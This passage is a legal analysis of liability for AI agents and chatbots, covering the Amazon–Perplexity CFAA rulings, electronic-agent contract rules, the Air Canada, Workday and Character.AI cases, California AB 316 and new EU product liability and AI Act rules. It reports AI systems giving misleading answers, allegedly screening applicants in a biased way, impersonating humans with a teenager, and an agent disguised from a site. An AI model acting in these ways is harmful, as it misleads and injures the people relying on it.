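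In March 2026 District Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that required Amazon to show, among other things, that it would probably win its case. Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser* reports that she found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". She ordered Perplexity to stay out of the password-protected parts of Amazon's systems and to destroy its copies of Amazon's data. The Ninth Circuit suspended the order a week later, before it took effect.

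Chesney's reasoning follows *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2016. Power ran a website that let people manage several social networks in one place. In 2008 it offered a prize to users who recruited friends, and with the users' permission it sent invitations from their Facebook accounts. Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop, and also blocked its IP address. Power switched to other addresses and continued.

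The court held that the users' permission was arguably enough at first, but not after the letter. It compared Power to someone who borrows the key to a friend's safe deposit box and then visits the bank with a shotgun. If the bank bans him, the friend's permission does not let him back in. The court added that breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the CFAA, which is why an express refusal like Amazon's letter matters. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), no court had applied this framework to AI agents before Amazon's case.

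*When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?*, a commentary on Chesney's ruling, objects that she never asked whether an AI agent is more like a browser or a human assistant with borrowed login details. A shop cannot normally object to the car a welcome customer arrives in, but it can ban the customer's assistant. The comparison with a human assistant would therefore help Amazon, while Perplexity needed the court to see Comet as a browser.

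The CFAA analysis changes when pages need no login, as in *hiQ v. LinkedIn*. hiQ collected public LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees might leave their jobs. LinkedIn sent it a letter like Facebook's, but in 2022 the Ninth Circuit held that the CFAA probably does not apply to pages that anyone can open, because they require no authorisation. *Power Ventures* concerned accounts behind passwords, so an agent that opens a customer's Amazon order history or checks out is closer to that case, while one that only compares prices on Amazon's public pages is closer to *hiQ*. A trial judge later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, however, and hiQ accepted a judgment against it for $500,000.

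### The Ninth Circuit's answer

The Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction on 4 August. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and the court read "whoever" to mean a person, which includes a company. The judges called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They concluded that users accessed Amazon through their own computers, with the Assistant's help, and distinguished *Power Ventures* on that basis. EFF, which had filed a brief supporting Perplexity, agrees that the users operate the tool.

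The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. They worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution for using an agent. They thought the remaining injunction factors also favoured Perplexity, because an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

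The Assistant is software, not a person, so either the user or Perplexity must have been accessing Amazon. Calling the Assistant a tool does not settle which, because a company can act through its software. Power's software was also a tool. The two cases differ because Power's own computers contacted Facebook, while Perplexity's servers, on the evidence before the court, never contacted Amazon's directly.

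This makes the result depend on a detail that users may never notice. If Perplexity ran the browser on its own servers and streamed the picture to the user, the shopper would give the same instructions and get the same grinder, but Perplexity's computers would be visiting Amazon. Wilson Sonsini concludes that companies offering agents should avoid direct connections between their systems and the sites their tools visit. The Supreme Court refused to let a similar technical difference decide *Aereo*, where a subscriber's click started each transmission. But *Aereo* concerned a copyright provision that Congress had written with cable systems in mind. The CFAA is a criminal law about access to computers, so the computer's location is a more natural test under it.

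The ruling is narrow. The judges wrote that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" and left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that agents with more autonomy, or more direct contact with a site's servers, could still violate the computer-access laws. The court also decided only which side was likely to win on the evidence so far.

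Eric Goldman, commenting alongside McCarthy, compares the ruling to *Cablevision*, where the customer who pressed "record" made the copy. He warns that courts will now examine how much each company helps its users, and that past an "invisible line" the company itself becomes the actor. In a 2007 case, Ticketmaster won against RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers buy scarce tickets in bulk. As Goldman understands it, the brokers ran the software themselves, but RMG relayed their requests through its own internet addresses to avoid blocks.

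Goldman also asks what happens to the users, since Amazon might sue them instead if they are the ones accessing its site. A CFAA claim against an ordinary customer looks weak while the account remains open, because Amazon has authorised the customer to use it and breaching Amazon's terms isn't enough for liability. But the judges noted that Amazon can still regulate access through those terms, so it could close the account of a customer who keeps using a banned agent.

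### The amended complaint

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the August ruling in place. On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the trial court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what its own servers did. If Amazon can prove that those servers contacted its own, the case will look much more like *Power Ventures*. The trial court appears not to have ruled on the new complaint by early December, so the Assistant can still shop on Amazon.

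Amazon now relies more on contract law, which is how LinkedIn eventually beat hiQ. But Amazon's Conditions of Use bind the customers who accepted them, and Perplexity does not become a party just because its users are. Amazon could argue that Perplexity accepted the conditions itself, perhaps when it managed Prime accounts. It could also argue that Perplexity broke its 2024 promise or wrongfully induced customers to break their agreements. The last claim would not require Amazon to show that Perplexity accessed anything.

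Amazon is now in the same dispute with Meta. It started blocking Meta's assistant, Muse, on 20 September, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon says Muse does not identify itself and appears to capture customers' login details. Meta says whatever users share goes into secure storage, where Muse can use it without seeing it. Under the Ninth Circuit's test, it would matter more whether Muse visits Amazon from Meta's computers or the customer's.

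### Orders placed by software

Computer-access law determines whether an agent may enter a site, but not who has to pay for what it orders. In the United States, the main rules on who pays are in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model law that every state except New York has adopted. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program that a person uses to start an action or respond to messages without a human reviewing each step. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. A program and a human can also form one.

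The word "agent" is misleading here. In ordinary agency law an agent is a person, and an employer can sometimes escape a contract because an employee exceeded the authority given. The Act's official comments treat an electronic agent as its user's tool, so someone whose software orders the wrong thing cannot easily argue that it lacked authority. (A separate group of employment cases asks whether a software vendor can be the agent of an employer.)

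Section 10 lets an individual who makes an error while dealing with another party's electronic agent cancel the result if the program offered no chance to prevent or correct the error. The individual must promptly report the mistake, take reasonable steps to return the goods, and not have benefited from them. The parties cannot exclude this right by contract. Ordinary contract law, including the law of mistake, governs other errors.

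Suppose a customer wants one machine from the retailer in the purchasing example but types "11", and the retailer's own assistant places the order without showing a summary. The assistant is the retailer's electronic agent, and the customer made the error, so section 10 lets the customer cancel. If the assistant had displayed the quantity and asked for confirmation, the customer would probably be bound. The retailer is bound by orders that its assistant accepts, even if no employee saw them, unless another rule, such as the law of mistake, lets it withdraw.

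Now suppose the customer asks a browser agent like Comet to buy one machine, and the agent enters 11 at the retailer's checkout. Section 14 allows a contract between the two programs, and the customer is the likely buyer because the agent was the customer's tool. Section 10 fits poorly because it covers an error "made by the individual", and this individual made none. The customer could answer that if the tool's acts count as the customer's own, its errors should too. That argument is fair, but no court seems to have ruled on it, and it would fail if the checkout page displayed the quantity before payment, even though only the agent saw it.

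That leaves the law of mistake, which usually helps a buyer if the seller knew or should have known of the error, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. A seller should be suspicious when a household orders 11 industrial machines, but not when it orders 11 packets of coffee.

Neither section makes the company behind the browser agent a party to the sale. The customer may owe the retailer for 11 machines and then have to recover the loss from that company, whose terms may limit its liability. In many states, negligence law is little help with purely financial losses. This outcome protects the retailer, which could not have known what the customer asked for, but it is harder on the customer because the company that planned the wrong step may bear none of the cost.

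### Whose act a tool call is

The same tool call can therefore count as the user's act for one purpose and the company's for another. The Ninth Circuit attributed the visit to the user, although Perplexity's servers chose each step. In *Bouck*, Judge Seeborg called advertising text that users had prompted Meta's creation. The rulings are compatible because the CFAA concerns who accessed a computer, while section 230 concerns who was responsible for content, even "in part". A negligence claim against Perplexity would raise the separate question of whether it took reasonable care in designing the agent.

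After *Amazon*, the most important facts about an agent's access to a site are whose computer contacts the site and whose account the agent uses. Many ordinary tool calls put the AI company in a weaker position than Comet's do, because a firm that runs the orchestrator as a service usually sends the request from its own servers, even when it uses the customer's login. If the customer runs the same software, the firm has only supplied it. Permission is less often in dispute when the tool's operator has invited AI systems to connect, as companies that publish a Model Context Protocol server generally have.

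The user's instruction matters more for attributing a particular purchase. A user who names a product and approves the final basket has made the decision, and the software has only carried it out. If the user instead tells an agent to keep the kitchen stocked, a system that the company designed chooses the product, price and seller. The user may still have to pay the seller, but has a better argument that the company should bear the cost of a foolish choice. A confirmation screen shifts responsibility towards the user only if it shows the detail that turned out to be wrong.

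Perplexity's disguise of its agent and Amazon's warnings matter more to whether Perplexity was at fault than to who visited the site. Withholding an identifying string did not make Perplexity the visitor, but a court could treat that choice as evidence that it knowingly helped users break Amazon's rules. Both can then be responsible, the user for breaking the agreement with Amazon and Perplexity for inducing the breach.

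The user may have only a record of the original request, and the shop may have only a record of the final order. If the company has deleted the instructions in between, it will be hard to show whether the user asked for 11 machines or the agent introduced the error.

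## Companies that deploy or supply someone else's AI

Perplexity built its shopping agent and offers it to users directly. The retailer in the purchasing example instead put its own name on an assistant that other firms largely built. An injured person will usually sue the retailer first, since it may be the only company they can identify. Three North American cases show how courts have treated the company that deals with the public and the companies that supply it.

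### Air Canada's chatbot

On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offered reduced bereavement fares, and according to its chatbot, people who had already travelled could claim one within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the chatbot's answer linked to a page on the same website where the policy excluded claims after travel. Moffatt bought tickets in both directions, applied within a week, and spent months asking for a refund. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused to pay.

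Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated it as a claim for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this caused a loss. Air Canada owed a duty of care because Moffatt was its customer.

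Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers thought this amounted to calling the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The BBC later attributed those words to the airline, but they are Rivers's. Rivers rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it.

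The correct page did not help Air Canada, which could not explain why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot or check one part of its website against another. The Munich court later rejected a similar argument from Google, which had pointed to the links in its AI Overviews.

Rivers awarded C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt paid and the estimated bereavement fares. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to C$812.02. (Two of his additions are each C$10 out, so on his own figures the damages should have been C$670.88.)

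Small claims decisions like this one do not bind other courts. Rivers had little evidence about the technology because Air Canada did not describe how the chatbot worked. The decision does not mention an outside supplier, so it leaves open whether one would share the liability. Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care, but did not examine how it had built or tested the chatbot. In practice, this approach comes close to making a company liable for any wrong answer its chatbot gives.

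This is fair when the answer concerns the company's own refund policy, because the company knows the policy and can easily test the assistant's answers about it. It is harder to justify for facts about other people. If the retailer's assistant invents a conviction for a supplier and the customer pays more for a machine elsewhere, the customer could bring a claim like Moffatt's. But the retailer does not know every supplier's criminal record, so a court should ask whether it took sensible precautions, such as connecting the assistant to the official register. The supplier did not rely on the answer, so it would still have to sue for defamation.

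### Workday and the employer's agent

Moffatt sued the company he had dealt with, but Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many employers use to collect and screen job applications. Mobley is a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression. He alleged that since 2017 he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and been rejected for all of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

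The federal laws against discrimination at work mainly bind employers, and in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, Workday argued that a software vendor was not one. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this argument in July 2024. The statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, and Lin held that a company becomes such an agent when an employer delegates a traditional function to it, such as rejecting applicants. The agent in this sense is Workday itself, not its software, unlike the "electronic agent" in contract law.

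Lin also explained why holding only employers liable would leave a gap. She imagined a vendor that secretly designs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Employers who do not know this have not discriminated intentionally, so nobody would be liable for the intentional discrimination if the law did not cover the vendor. But the vendor's liability does not excuse the employer. Lin cited a 1978 Supreme Court case for the rule that employers cannot avoid their duties by delegating them.

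Supplying a tool does not by itself make a company the employer's agent. If an employer sorts workers by date of birth in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet company is not its agent. Nor is an email company whose service delivers the rejections. Neither program takes part in choosing whom to hire. Workday's software allegedly did, by recommending some applicants and rejecting others instead of applying the employers' criteria "in a rote way". It made no difference to Lin that software did this work rather than a person reading CVs.

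Her examples leave a difficult case between them, in which an employer gives a general-purpose model a pile of CVs and asks it to pick the best ten. The model takes part in the decision far more than a spreadsheet does, but the company behind it never offered to screen applicants and may not know that anyone is using it for that. Workday, by contrast, advertised that its product could move candidates forward automatically. Delegation normally requires somebody to accept the task, so the vendor of a dedicated hiring product is a much more natural agent than the model company.

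The July 2024 ruling decided only which claims could continue. Judge Lin dismissed the plaintiff's claims of intentional discrimination because he had not shown that Workday meant its tools to discriminate. She allowed his claims of disparate impact, which concern practices that disproportionately exclude a protected group, regardless of intent.

In May 2025 Lin provisionally let the age claim proceed as a collective action, which other applicants over 40 could join. The US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed Workday to contest the collective action once the parties had exchanged more evidence. In June 2026 Lin ruled that California's discrimination law could apply to applicants outside the state, because Workday had allegedly acted from its headquarters in California. According to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening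 Tools* (2026), she also let a claim proceed that the software uses gaps in employment history as a proxy for disability. Workday denies the allegations and says that its tools assess only qualifications and do not make hiring decisions.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up that group and to refuse the wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's argument that two companies built the three disputed features using different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. A hearing is due on 9 March 2027 (Mills, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, 2026).

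Workday's argument could matter as much as the ruling on agency. If the employers' settings caused most of the rejections, each applicant may have to sue separately and prove what one employer's version of the software did, which few people could afford. The applicants have a better case for suing together if they can show that a shared component disadvantaged them whatever the settings. Lin thought in 2024 that more than 100 rejections across many industries made such a component plausible, but the applicants now need evidence of it.

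### Character.AI and the supplier of a component

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* applied product liability, the law on defective goods, to a chatbot. Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he killed himself in February 2024, after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters, celebrities and therapists. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google.

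In Florida, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it was not careless, but courts generally do not count ideas or words as products. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida therefore separated the design of Character Technologies' app from its content. She drew on a case about a Lyft driver who hit someone, allegedly because Lyft's app had distracted the driver. Lyft's app counted as a product because the claim concerned how it worked, not any ideas in it.

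Garcia made both kinds of complaint. She objected to content, namely sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. She also alleged that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent material, and made its characters imitate human mannerisms. Conway held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects of this second kind.

The distinction is clear for age checks but less clear for mannerisms, because a character that writes "Uhm" or insists that it is a real person does so in words. A claimant could describe almost any harmful answer as the result of a design choice, and the limit on suing over words would then mean little. Courts could reasonably keep the limit by asking whether the company could have removed the danger by changing a general feature, without judging particular statements. The defendants also argued that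 the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, but Conway said she was "not prepared" to treat it as speech at that stage.

These claims avoid much of the dispute over section 230 immunity. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) notes that courts have let claims about the design of AI systems proceed without discussing that immunity.

The founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had developed a chatbot model called LaMDA at Google, which declined to release it for safety reasons. They left in 2021 to start the company. Google began supplying the company with cloud computing in 2023, and in August 2024 Google licensed its technology in a $2.7 billion deal and rehired both men.

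Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app. Conway applied the rules for companies that make a component, a role for which new EU product law has its own provisions. In Florida such a company can be liable in two ways:

- The component was itself defective and caused the harm.
- The company substantially participated in building the component into the product, this made the product defective, and the defect caused the harm.

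Conway did not think it enough that Character.AI resembled technology Google had published. But Garcia also alleged that Google's engineers had first built the underlying model, that Google had contributed intellectual property to the app, and that the app could not have existed without Google's specialised processors. Conway contrasted these allegations with an earlier case, in which a company's ordinary cooperation with a carmaker in designing car seats did not amount to substantial participation in the car's design.

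Conway also let Garcia claim that Google had aided and abetted the app maker's wrongdoing. This claim required actual knowledge and substantial help. Conway thought Google's internal research on LaMDA's dangers could show that knowledge. Selling a routine service does not count as substantial help. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court refused to hold Twitter liable for a terrorist attack, since the Islamic State had used the platform like any other user. Google, by contrast, had allegedly tailored its service to Character.AI's needs.

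The Star's *Google, AI firm must face lawsuit filed by a mother* (2025) reported Google's statement that it was "entirely separate" from Character.AI and had made no part of the app. No court decided whether that was true. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reported that, according to a filing of 7 January 2026, Garcia had agreed to settle with the app's maker, both founders and Google. The defendants also settled four other cases. The court dismissed Garcia's lawsuit, and JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that the parties had 90 days to finalise the agreement or ask to reopen the case.

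Conway's order is therefore a trial judge's view of untested allegations, but it gives some guidance on ordinary suppliers. A model company that sells every customer the same access is in a stronger position than Google was, unless the model itself is defective. If its engineers help a customer adapt the model for children, it comes closer to falling under the second rule. A company that only rents out standard servers should usually be safe. None of this would help the supplier in the purchasing example much, because product liability mainly covers physical injury and property damage, not harm to reputation.

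### California's ban on blaming the AI

California has since ruled out the argument that Rivers thought Air Canada was making. Under Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. Those verbs cover most of the companies behind the purchasing assistant, including the retailer that only uses it.

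The law may have little effect on its own. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) used Air Canada as its example and acknowledged that no defendant was known to have succeeded with this defence. A supporter of the bill pointed out that it does not make a claimant's case easier to prove. A claimant like Moffatt would still have to show a duty, carelessness, reliance and a loss.

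The business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that courts would read the bill as excluding all evidence about how an AI behaved. The Senate amended the bill on 2 September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remain, according to the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025). Defendants keep every other affirmative defence. They can still argue that the AI did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that another person or company was at fault.

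The retailer cannot say that the assistant acted on its own, but it can make a similar argument as a foreseeability defence, that no careful company would have expected the assistant to invent a conviction. This argument is better because the retailer has to show what it knew and how it tested the system. However, it is likely to succeed less often over time, since companies now know that models make things up.

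The defence that someone else was at fault matters most when several companies contributed. The retailer cannot defend itself by blaming the model, but it can argue that the company that made the model was at fault. If both companies were at fault for a physical injury, California law makes each liable for all of the victim's economic losses, such as medical bills, but only for its own share of pain and suffering. A defendant therefore has a good reason to show that another firm's component failed.

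Connecticut has a narrower rule. Since 1 October 2026, Mills reports, employers there cannot use AI as a defence to a discrimination claim.

### Who pays in the end

The companies can agree among themselves who will bear the cost of a claim, usually through an indemnity, a promise by one company to cover another's losses from certain kinds of claim. The contract often also caps what each side can owe the other, for instance at the fees paid over the past year.

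These agreements bind only the companies that made them. Suppose a court orders the retailer to pay the wrongly accused supplier $200,000, and the orchestrator firm has promised to cover up to $30,000 of claims over false answers. The retailer must pay the supplier in full and can then recover $30,000, which leaves it $170,000 out of pocket. It cannot tell the supplier to collect from the orchestrator firm instead. If the retailer had promised to bear all such losses, the supplier could still sue the orchestrator firm, which could then recover the money from the retailer. In either case, the company relying on the promise recovers nothing if the company that made it is insolvent.

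Terms that the injured person has accepted, by contrast, might limit a claim. Air Canada relied on conditions in its tariff, but Rivers rejected this defence because the airline never produced them. The law also generally allows minors' contracts to be disaffirmed, and Garcia disaffirmed any that her son had made with Character.AI.

An indemnity can also influence how a company runs its system. In September 2023 Microsoft promised to defend business customers of its Copilot products against copyright claims over the output, provided they used the built-in filters. A retailer with a similar promise would have a financial reason to leave the filters on. The retailer would still bear the cost of a false accusation in the output, because the promise covers only copyright.

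Courts do not always enforce an indemnity when the law places a duty on a particular company. In *Equal Rights Center v. Niles Bolton Associates* (2010), the Fourth Circuit did not let an apartment developer pass the whole cost of breaking disability law to its architect, because the judges thought developers would take less care if they could. In *City of Los Angeles v. AECOM* (2017), the Ninth Circuit let the city recover from a contractor under their agreement, but only for the contractor's own part in the breach. Neither case involved software, but if courts applied the Ninth Circuit's approach to hiring tools, an employer could make a vendor pay for a biased component but not for bias caused by the employer's own settings.

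## What counts as part of the product under new EU law

In *Garcia*, the judge had to work out from older cases whether a chatbot app was a product and when a company could be liable for a component of it. The European Union now has written rules on both points. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products even if they took care, and it expressly counts software as a product. A second law, the AI Act, determines which company must make an AI system safe.

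The purchasing assistant's false accusation injures nobody physically, so it is a poor test of these rules. Suppose a company sells a tablet dispenser to people who manage their medicines at home. Its AI system answers questions, works out each dose and releases the tablets. A patient with arthritis should take methotrexate once a week, but the device releases a dose every day, and she ends up in hospital with severe poisoning. The wrong interval could have come from a medicines database the manufacturer built in, a web page the AI system found by open search, or a tool her daughter connected to the device.

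### Start date and national laws

The directive covers products that a company first supplies in the EU after 8 December 2026. (The EU corrected this date in May. The original text had 9 December, which would have left products supplied on that day under neither this directive nor the 1985 one it replaces.) The 1985 directive still governs older products, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether it applies to software. A dispenser sold in 2025 could come under the new rules if a software update substantially modifies it, because a substantially modified product counts as a new one.

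Each member state has to write the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026, and some will be late. A late-summer survey by the law firm Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had draft laws, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Austria consulted on a draft until 12 November, but its government had not sent a bill to parliament by early December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

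The delays matter to the patient because people generally cannot rely on an EU directive directly against a private company. In a state that misses the deadline, she would have to sue under the old national law, although courts must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they can.

### Product, component and control

Four definitions determine how far a product extends:

- A product is any movable item, including software.
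- A component is anything, tangible or intangible, that someone builds into a product or connects with it. Related services count as components.
- A related service is an integrated or connected digital service without which the product could not perform one or more of its functions.
- The manufacturer's control covers components that the manufacturer integrates, connects or supplies, and those that it authorises or consents to someone else integrating, connecting or supplying. A product also stays within the manufacturer's control while the manufacturer can supply updates.

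Software counts as a product under the new EU law whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. A company that puts its own name on a product counts as its manufacturer, even if other firms built all of it.

The European Union gives the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system as an example of a related service. Internet access is not a related service, because a manufacturer cannot control it, but a device that becomes dangerous when the connection drops can still be defective. A manufacturer consents to another firm's component if it presents the component as part of its own product. Merely making a connection technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to prohibit the component does not count as consent.

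"Control" under the Product Liability Directive depends on who brought the component into the product, whereas in *Coyote System* it depended on how a company distributed its users' information. A passive tool server could therefore be neutral under the Digital Services Act and still be a component for which the device manufacturer is liable.

### Information and uncovered harm

Information is not a product, so the directive does not apply to the content of an e-book or a media file. The Court of Justice had reached a similar result in 2021 in *VI v Krone*. An Austrian newspaper recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain and told readers to leave it on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said two to five minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a skin reaction. The Court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

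The dispenser's manufacturer might argue that a wrong dosing interval is also just bad advice. That argument is weak if the device releases tablets, because the directive covers software partly on the ground that it can cause damage "through its execution". It is stronger if the device only displays an answer and the patient takes the tablets from a packet. Even then, a court could reasonably treat a wrong dose as a defect in the software, because the manufacturer built it to work out doses. A general chatbot that gives the same answer is closer to the newspaper. No court has yet ruled on this distinction under the new directive.

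Only people can claim under the directive, not companies. It covers three kinds of harm:

- Death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological damage.
- Damage to property, except the defective product itself and property that the owner uses exclusively for work.
- Loss or corruption of data that the owner does not use for work.

Purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination are not by themselves grounds for a claim, so job applicants like Mobley would have to rely on other laws.

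The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make it easier to prove that a company was at fault, but later withdrew it. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, argues for a new attempt in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). Lawmakers disagree about whether to bring such rules back, according to an October report, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

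### How the companies share liability

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Courts must consider its design, its foreseeable use, its ability to keep learning and the foreseeable effect of other products that people connect to it. A warning cannot make an unsafe product safe, so the manufacturer could not avoid liability just by telling the patient to check every dose with her doctor.

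The manufacturer of the finished product is liable for a defective component within its control. The component's maker is also liable if the component made the product defective. Their liability is joint and several, so if the patient's losses are €60,000, she can claim the full sum from either company, though only once. The company that pays can then seek a share from the other under national law. No contract can limit what the patient receives, but a small software firm and the device manufacturer can agree in advance that the manufacturer will not try to recover the money from the firm.

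The component maker has a defence if it can prove that the defect came from the finished product's design or its manufacturer's instructions. For example, the database firm would escape liability if its database correctly listed "10 mg once a week" but the dispenser's own software read the amount and ignored the interval.

A manufacturer can usually avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it supplied the product. It cannot use this defence when the defect comes from software or a related service within its control. For example, if a database firm whose service is within the manufacturer's control introduces an error a year after the sale, the manufacturer remains liable.

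A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, becomes a manufacturer. Product safety law determines which modifications are substantial. Where that law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also changes the hazard, creates a new one or increases the risk. A home-care company that replaces the dispenser's model before supplying the device to its clients could meet both conditions. It would not be liable if it proved the defect was in a part its modification did not affect.

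Under the directive, a third party's contribution does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. If a hacker exploits a security flaw that made the dispenser defective, the manufacturer still owes the patient full compensation. Only carelessness by the patient, or by someone she is responsible for, can reduce her claim. In California, by contrast, a defendant who shows that another company was also at fault may pay less for pain and suffering.

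### AI systems and their suppliers under the AI Act

The AI Act regulates how companies build, test and use AI systems, and places most duties on the provider, the company that offers the system under its own name. It does not give injured people a claim for compensation.

Article 3 of the AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and may adapt after deployment. It must also infer from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This distinguishes it from software that only follows rules written by people. The European Commission's *AI Act* page refers companies to guidelines on this definition, but the guidelines do not bind courts. The definition does not list an AI system's parts, so it does not settle whether a search service or a filter is part of one.

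Under recital 97 of the Act, a model becomes an AI system only when further components, such as a user interface, are added. This makes sense because the same model can work in a dispenser or a word processor, and a safety test must consider what the finished system is for. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties under the Act. Under the Product Liability Directive, a model can still be a component of the dispenser, so the firm that developed the model may be liable if the model is defective.

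The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models include a rule of thumb for companies that modify someone else's model. Such a company becomes the provider of the modified model only if its retraining used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Connecting a model to a search service or a tool requires no retraining, so it does not make a company its provider.

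The heaviest duties concern high-risk AI systems. Article 25(1) turns a deployer or another company into the provider of such a system in three situations, which Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, also lists:

- It puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
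- It changes the purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

An employer that sets up a general chatbot to rank job applicants could fall into the third situation, because recruitment is a high-risk use.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended these rules in July 2026. When a new company becomes the provider, the original provider loses that role for that system but must cooperate by supplying documentation, explaining known limitations and failure modes, and giving technical access for testing. It owes none of this help if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The employer could therefore take on a provider's duties without any right to the chatbot company's help.

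Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any company that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. This duty does not apply to those who publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence, unless they are publishing a general-purpose AI model.

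The Product Liability Directive treats open-source software differently from the AI Act. It exempts free and open-source software, including models, if the developer supplies it outside a commercial activity. A manufacturer that builds such software into a product is still liable for defects in the software. A volunteer group that publishes a general-purpose model could be exempt from product liability but still need a written agreement with the dispenser's manufacturer under the AI Act. Such agreements may be hard to arrange for a model that anyone can download.

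Most of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but the July amendments postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 25. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for the rules on listed uses such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for those on AI in regulated products. The later date would apply to the dispenser if it is a medical device that needs an outside safety assessment.

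The dispenser might never come directly under Article 25. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to another list in the Act, as LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) reported. For products on that list, the AI Act leaves most requirements to sector-specific law. The July amendments made this change for machinery but not for medical devices.

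### Three causes of the same wrong dose

If the database wrongly lists methotrexate as a daily medicine, the dispenser's manufacturer is liable. The database is a related service because the dispenser cannot work out doses without it, and the manufacturer integrated it. The database firm might argue that it supplied only information, but the traffic data example suggests otherwise, because both devices act on a continuous supply of data. The firm could also point out that the directive makes the "manufacturer" of a component liable without separately mentioning service providers. The patient can recover everything from the device manufacturer whether or not the database firm is also liable.

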